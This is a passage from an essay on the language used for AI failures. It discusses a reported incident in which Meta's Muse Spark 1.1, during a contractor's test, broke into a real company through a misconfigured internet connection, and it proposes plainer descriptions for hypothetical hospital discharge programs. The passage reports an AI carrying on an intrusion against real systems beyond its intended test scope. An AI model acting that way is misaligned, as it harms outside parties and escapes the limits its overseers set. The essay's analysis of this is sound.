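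Irregular is not a clear example of Elish's crumple zone. It was running the test and did not deny the fault, which it described as the same one that had affected Anthropic's tests. But Anthropic had described that fault differently, as "a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us". Unlike Meta's wording, Anthropic's includes the company itself, though it leaves open how much of the fault was the company's.

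There was no good evidence for calling Meta's model morally stupid in the sense that concerns caring. Hamit reports that the models in Anthropic's cases had been told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet connection, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of it. Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. Suppose a hospital tells a nurse that a cupboard contains only dummy drugs for a training exercise, and he throws them all away. If the drugs turn out to be real, he has made a terrible mistake, but he isn't callous. If Meta's model had similar instructions, it was more like version 1, which lacks an important fact, than version 2, which records the fact and ignores it. The press reports of Meta's statement did not mention what the model's instructions were.

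The label is slightly more useful in the sense that concerns judgement. A misconfiguration explains how the model could reach a real company, but not why it carried on once it was there. If there were signs that the target was real, a careful human tester would have stopped to ask, just as the nurse should have stopped if the boxes in the cupboard had patients' names on them. People who hear "misconfiguration" can easily miss the question of why the model carried on. A moral word would have led them to ask it, though it wouldn't have given them the answer. Meta promised "a full retrospective" once it had the facts, and that would be the place to answer it.

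The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI, avoids most of these problems in its entry on the case. The entry lists who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Meta appears as both a developer and a deployer, Irregular as a deployer, and Muse Spark 1.1 as the system allegedly involved. The entry is dull to read, but it includes everyone involved. A newspaper could have written something similar: "Meta's AI broke into a real company during a test that its contractor had left connected to the internet, and Meta didn't notice."

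### What to say about the three programs

A good replacement for the label should describe what the program gets wrong, so that the staff know which patients to worry about. It should also make clear what somebody could do about the problem.

| Program | In place of "morally stupid" | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | "It takes no account of who will be at home." | Give it the missing information and make its calculation use it |
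| Version 2 | "It records dangers to patients, but they don't affect its decisions." | Make the assessments count, or have a doctor read them before anyone leaves |
| Version 3 | "It protects only the patients its rule describes." | Look for patients in danger whom the rule doesn't cover, such as the frail man of seventy-nine |

None of these descriptions implies that the program has a mind, and anyone can check them against its code or its record. They also give a nurse reason to be careful about different things, whereas calling the program "morally stupid" would lead her to distrust all three versions equally. With version 1, she should ask patients about their homes, because she can't infer anything from the program not mentioning them. With version 2, she should read the notes, which are usually right, and ignore the decision. With version 3, she can worry a little less about an 84-year-old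 who lives alone, but should worry about someone slightly younger.

These descriptions may sound too mild for something that leaves a woman on her kitchen floor. Anyone who wants to condemn the programs can add that they are unfit to plan discharges, which is a moral criticism that doesn't imply malice. It also raises the question of who gave them the work. If the hospital bought the successor that really wanted empty beds, "callous" might be the right word, and a milder one would be misleading.

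During the week that version 2 is still running, the managers could put up a notice: "We set this program to free beds. Its notes about patients are usually right, but it doesn't use them to decide who goes home. Read the notes before you let anyone leave." The notice is longer than "morally stupid", but a nurse on her first night could learn from it what to do and who set the program to free beds.
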